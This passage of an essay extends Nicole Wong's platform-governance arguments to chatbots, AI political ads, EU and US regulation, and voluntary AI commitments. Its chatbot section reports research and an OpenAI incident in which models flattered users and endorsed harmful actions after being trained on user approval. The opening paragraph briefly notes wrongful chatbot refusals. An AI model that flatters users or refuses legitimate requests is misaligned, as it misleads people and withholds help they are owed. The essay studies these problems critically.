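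A reasonable appeals process for a chatbot would differ from a platform's. Overturning a single refusal is of little use to someone who needed the answer last week. The company would help users more by collecting wrong refusals, finding which part of the system caused them, and testing the next version against them.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Although Wong hasn't applied the argument about engagement and personalization to chatbots, it is easy to extend to them. A chatbot has no outrageous posts to promote, but it can agree with users. A company that trains its model on what users like may end up with a sycophantic one, which flatters users or agrees with them too much.

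In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) tested how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They asked 11 leading models for personal advice and compared the answers with human ones. The models endorsed the user's actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

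The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

That last result matters most for Wong's argument. In the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, users were less happy with the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose for them, so a company could in principle have found the problem by asking them. In this study, people preferred the answers that left them less willing to make up with a friend or partner, so following their stated preferences would make the problem worse. The study measured people's intentions straight after they talked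 to the model, so it can't show whether they behaved any differently a month later.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people so heavily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

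The cause was approval, which is not quite engagement in Wong's sense, because a company could train for it without caring about time spent or advertising. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), had already found that people comparing answers sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic one to a correct one. So removing advertising wouldn't solve the problem, although OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it one more reason to want people to come back.

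There is less evidence on personalization, but it points the same way. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park, Viana and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models behaved with and without that history. Models tended to be more agreeable with it, and the largest increases came with memory profiles, the short summaries of a user that some chatbots keep. The sample was small, and the effect varied between models. A chatbot's memory of someone's job or allergies is also plainly useful, unlike a feed's record of what made them angry.

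On this evidence, Wong's lesson about design goals applies well to generative AI, with approval in place of outrage. A chatbot company is also better placed to act on it than Facebook was, because it can measure sycophancy before release and train against it.

### Synthetic political media

Two of Wong's "slow food" pillars, authenticity and context, seem clearly relevant to AI-made political advertising. This too extends Wong's argument, since the essay that proposed the pillars doesn't mention AI.

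Spending to promote AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026), based on a count from the journalism institute Poynter. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70 per cent of them didn't disclose it.

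These figures measure how common the technique has become, but not how much deception there was. Some campaigns used AI to generate footage they would once have bought from a stock library, such as a factory or a family at breakfast, and failing to disclose this misleads nobody about anything important. But another advert showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave. A rule that treats both uses alike will produce many labels that voters learn to ignore.

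Whether labels work depends on their purpose. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels said how the image was made, while others warned that it might mislead. Every label made people less likely to believe the claim accompanying the image, but labels that only said the image was AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

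Labels may have even less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and others nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and although nearly everyone believed the label they saw, the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. This isn't obviously a failure, because it doesn't matter much who wrote an argument if the argument is sound.

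Labels can also do harm by making people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi found in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024) that labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling headlines false.

These studies support Wong's "context" over "authenticity", at least if authenticity means a "made with AI" label. The Texas advert needed a notice saying that the candidate never said these words. Someone has to check that before writing the notice, which requires the expensive human judgement that automatic labels were supposed to avoid.

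Conversely, a politician caught on camera can now say that the real video is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians recover support when people had read about it, but the researchers found no such benefit when people had seen video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so the finding about video may no longer hold.

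Cameras and editing software can now attach a signed record of where a file came from, which would help prove that a recording is genuine. But the people who most need to be believed may be the least able to use it, because someone in Wael Abbas's position would have to show that the footage was real without revealing its source to the police.

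## Company rules or public oversight

Companies write nearly all the rules about what people can post online or get a chatbot to produce, and can change them at will, as Meta did when it dropped its fact-checkers. Wong thinks public regulation is overdue, and said on the Knight First Amendment Institute podcast that the best time for it was ten years ago but "the second-best time is tomorrow". Yet Wong dislikes much of what legislators have proposed, and promoted voluntary standards while at Google.

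### Private parks and public squares

Wong compares platforms to private parks, where the owner can ban loud music and a visitor who dislikes the rule can go elsewhere. Some people argue that a few platforms now matter so much to public life that their owners should have to run them like public squares, where anyone may speak. Wong suggested on the podcast that this could be the wrong way to look at it, and that perhaps "we should make a policy choice about building a public square".

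In the Knight Foundation essay, Wong mentions two ideas along these lines as illustrations, without choosing between them. One is the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's work on digital public infrastructure, meaning online spaces that serve a civic purpose. The other is a proposal by the campaign group Free Press and others to tax services that carry targeted advertising and use the money to fund public service media and local journalism.

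A public square would have its own problems. If the US government ran it, the First Amendment would apply, and the service would fill with lawful spam, as Alex Stamos has warned. An independent body could run it with public money, as public broadcasters do, but Congress can withdraw that money. It withdrew federal funding for public broadcasting in 2025.

It's also unclear who should make the decisions in the private parks. When someone asked whether Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, should be the only person deciding what a platform carries, Wong said no, but added, "I'm not sure the answer is that it has to be many." A vote isn't obviously better. In November 2022 Elon Musk polled Twitter's users on whether to reinstate Donald Trump. More than 15 million accounts responded, and Musk followed the result. Voters didn't have to give a reason or apply a rule that would also cover the next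 suspended user. Courts couldn't take over the routine work either. By Evelyn Douek's count, the US Supreme Court has decided about 247 First Amendment cases in its history, while Facebook was taking down about 23,339 items a minute in the third quarter of 2022.

As an alternative, Wong tentatively suggests having many venues, each with its own rules, because a platform that tries to please everyone will always fail. Stamos said on the same podcast that one drawback is that some groups radicalise themselves on permissive sites and then post milder material on the big ones. Having more venues gives ordinary users a real choice but doesn't remove the worst material.

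### Voluntary standards at Google

In 2008 Wong told senators that Google didn't act as a gatekeeper and didn't check most uploads in advance, just as a phone company doesn't listen to calls. Google had spent more than 18 months in talks with other companies, human rights groups, investors and academics about how to respond when governments demanded censorship or users' personal information. Wong hoped the talks would produce a set of principles and a way for companies to show they were following them.

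The result was the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a voluntary code of conduct on free expression and privacy that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched with these groups later that year. At a March 2010 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Google Predicament* (2010), Wong said foreign regulators would tell Google to do something because "the guys down the street are doing this". Companies with the same principles, she explained, could refuse together. Google also assessed a country's censorship and surveillance laws before it put staff there, so it could try to avoid making promises it couldn't keep.

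Wong wanted governments to accept firmer obligations than the companies had. The 2008 statement urged the United States to use trade agreements to seek binding commitments on the free flow of information, and to press more countries to ratify the UN treaty that protects free expression. By 2010 Wong was suggesting that internet openness could be a condition of development aid. According to *Google's Plan for Promoting Internet Openness* (2010), Wong also told reporters that taking censorship to the World Trade Organization was "well worth consideration".

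Some legislators had already lost patience with voluntary commitments. Datamation's *senate leader blasts tech industry plans net freedom law* reports that Senator Dick Durbin, who had secured the three companies' commitments to join the GNI in 2008, now called the industry, with a few exceptions, "unwilling to regulate itself". He planned a bill under which internet companies could be sued or prosecuted if they didn't make reasonable efforts to protect human rights.

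The House hearing gave Durbin some support. Many companies hadn't joined the GNI. Microsoft had, but its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had reportedly called Google's decision to stop censoring results in China irrational. Wong said the remark puzzled Google because it didn't match three years of conversations inside the group. Rebecca MacKinnon, a researcher who helped found the GNI, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the group wouldn't have got as far as it had without the threat of legislation. Google itself had endorsed a bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, that would have required companies to disclose what they censored and to keep personal data out of reach of repressive governments.

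Secrecy also weakened the GNI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, left in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. It had concluded that the companies couldn't speak freely about what the government was making them do. A voluntary code couldn't solve this problem, because companies can't keep a promise to be open if the law orders them to stay silent.

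### What had changed by 2021

John Perry Barlow's 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" predicted that online communities would govern themselves through ethics and enlightened self-interest. Wong shared much of that optimism at the time. In the essay, Wong calls it "terribly naive" but still thinks parts of it came true.

By then Wong thought that the misuse of a platform might be worse than a government blocking it. A code for resisting governments was little help against trolls, foreign propaganda or a feed that promoted both. Wong told Recode that Congress used to ask how Google could undermine democratic values by censoring in China, but by 2018 was asking, "Why aren't you censoring more?"

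Wong had also moved away from comparing these companies to a phone company. In 2018, Wong said that they didn't want all the duties of a media company but weren't a "dumb pipe" either, and that the law might need a new category for them.

### Four constraints

The essay's framework comes from Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who pictured a person as a dot with four forces pressing on it: law, norms, markets and code (how engineers build a product). Wong applies the idea to the whole internet economy.

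Suppose a platform's feed rewards outrage. Law, the market, social norms and code could each act as a constraint. A law could impose fines for exploiting private data to work out what upsets each user. Advertisers could leave, as some large brands did after finding their adverts next to vile YouTube videos. Users could come to think less of people who pass on rumours. An engineer could add a pause before anyone reposts an article they haven't opened.

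The constraints also affect one another. A change in code that reduces a company's advertising revenue may not last unless the law or the market supports it.

Wong wants "nuanced legislation" that restrains the largest companies, punishes exploitative practices and gives new competitors room to grow. These aims can conflict, because a start-up may struggle to pay for paperwork that Google can easily afford. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the heaviest duties only on the largest services.

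Wong has also opposed the ban on TikTok and favoured a comprehensive federal privacy law, which would address one of the concerns behind the ban. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, partly because the Chinese government might obtain Americans' data. A privacy law would limit what every company can collect, including data brokers who might sell the same information, without closing a service that about 170 million Americans used. It would do much less to stop China from influencing what Americans watched, which was the other fear. The Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law in January 2025, relying on the concern about data.

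### Prescreening and deadlines

The essay criticises proposals that would make platforms prescreen material, remove it quickly or leave it up. Wong had made the case against prescreening in 2010, when House committee chair Howard Berman asked what would be wrong with making a company liable if it had a nearly flawless filter. Wong pointed to Italy, where a court had just convicted three Google executives over a user's bullying video. Google had taken the video down within hours of hearing from law enforcement. An appeal court later acquitted the executives. People were uploading 20 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and Wong said a prescreening requirement would hinder the kind of service that had carried footage of protests in Iran and Burma.

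Berman then asked about a company that reviews material and promotes it for profit. "I think that that is different," Wong replied, and she described how YouTube lets copyright holders claim videos. The exchange was brief and mostly about copyright, but her concession was important because large platforms now make much of their money by choosing which posts to show people, and a chatbot company's own system writes the answers.

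Short deadlines can also lead companies to delete lawful posts. A company that risks a large fine for leaving an illegal post up and nothing for deleting a lawful one will delete whatever it has doubts about. France's Constitutional Council struck down the main parts of a 2020 law largely for this reason. The law would have given platforms 24 hours to remove some kinds of illegal material and one hour for terrorist content or child abuse images that the authorities had flagged. Wong told Recode that insisting on no mistakes "paralyzes a company that's trying to do the right thing".

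The argument is weaker where context rarely changes whether a post should come down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Every extra day badly harms the victim, and there is seldom a historical or political reason to keep the image up. False complaints are still a risk, but a deadline seems much better suited to these images than to a broad rule on hate speech or misinformation.

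### The case for company discretion

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that public oversight gives power over speech to people with an interest in using it. Personal offense is a poor basis for deciding what everyone else can read, but Wong said on the Knight First Amendment Institute podcast that regulators don't get very upset about a platform's content until it offends them or one of their constituents.

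The US Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this argument legal force. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and Florida had restricted how platforms could treat political candidates and news organisations. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company that selects and orders other people's posts for a feed makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state can't override those choices just to get a better balance of views.

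Wong agrees with much of this. She also sees a platform's tone as the company's own expression, and she objects to laws that forbid removing content as well as laws that require it.

The decision could also protect engagement-based ranking, which Wong most wants to change. If a feed is the company's speech, Congress probably can't order Facebook to rank posts by accuracy instead of engagement. However, the majority said it wasn't dealing with feeds that respond solely to how users behave, without regard to any content standards. Engagement ranking comes close to that description, so the law on the systems Wong criticises is unsettled. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice at all if it uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on the tool to determine what that means.

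A privacy law may therefore be more promising in the United States than a law about ranking. Limiting the data a company can use for personalization would change its feed without requiring it to show particular opinions.

### The case for binding duties

The case for public oversight is that companies have had two decades to fix these problems and have little reason to make changes that cost them money. The EU's Digital Services Act is one example of binding rules. Its strictest rules have applied since 2023 to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must explain removals and hear appeals, assess and reduce the risks their designs create, pay for independent audits and share data with researchers. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual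 turnover.

The Act avoids Wong's main objection because it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. It also regulates systems more than individual posts, which is consistent with the argument about design pillars.

The enforcement record is mixed. The quickest success involved TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain with points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened a case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU. This is almost exactly what Wong's argument calls for, because a regulator got a company to remove a feature designed to increase engagement.

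The case against X went more slowly. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and took two years to impose a €120 million fine, the first under the Act. The fine covered a misleading "verified" badge, a poor public record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission was still investigating the harder questions about illegal content and manipulation. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the Act because of their addictive design.

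None of this yet shows that Europeans see less abuse or believe fewer false things. Some evidence also supports the fear of political interference. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, wrote to Musk about its obligations just before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. The Commission said it hadn't approved the letter's timing or wording, but a company would have good reason to read it as a threat.

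Requiring companies to explain their decisions, hear appeals and give researchers access to data still seems worthwhile. These duties don't require an official to decide which lawful opinions people may read, and they would have let outsiders test claims about ranking that only Meta can now test.

### Voluntary promises about AI

The debate over AI in late 2026 resembles the one Wong took part in at Google. On 29 September the AI industry got its own voluntary code, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards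 for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

As with the GNI, lawmakers have proposed legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

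Approving a model before release is only loosely comparable to the prescreening that Wong opposes. A regulator would examine one model before millions of people use it, which is far more manageable than checking every video. But the regulator would need staff who can do the job, and Wong told Recode in 2018 that the US government hadn't hired enough technically skilled people and had to compete with private companies' pay.

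Wong hasn't taken a public position on the accord or these bills, but said in the same interview that companies should label bots, including voice systems that sound human, and that countries should agree on acceptable uses of AI. The comment on international agreement was mainly about facial recognition and competition with China.

The Mozilla Foundation, whose board Wong chairs according to Mozilla's wiki page *Foundation*, has gone further. Its undated petition, *Sign the Petition and Support Mozilla’s Call for Trustworthy AI*, asks for enforceable regulation of AI, "rejecting self-regulation". The foundation's position is blunter than anything Wong has said about platforms.
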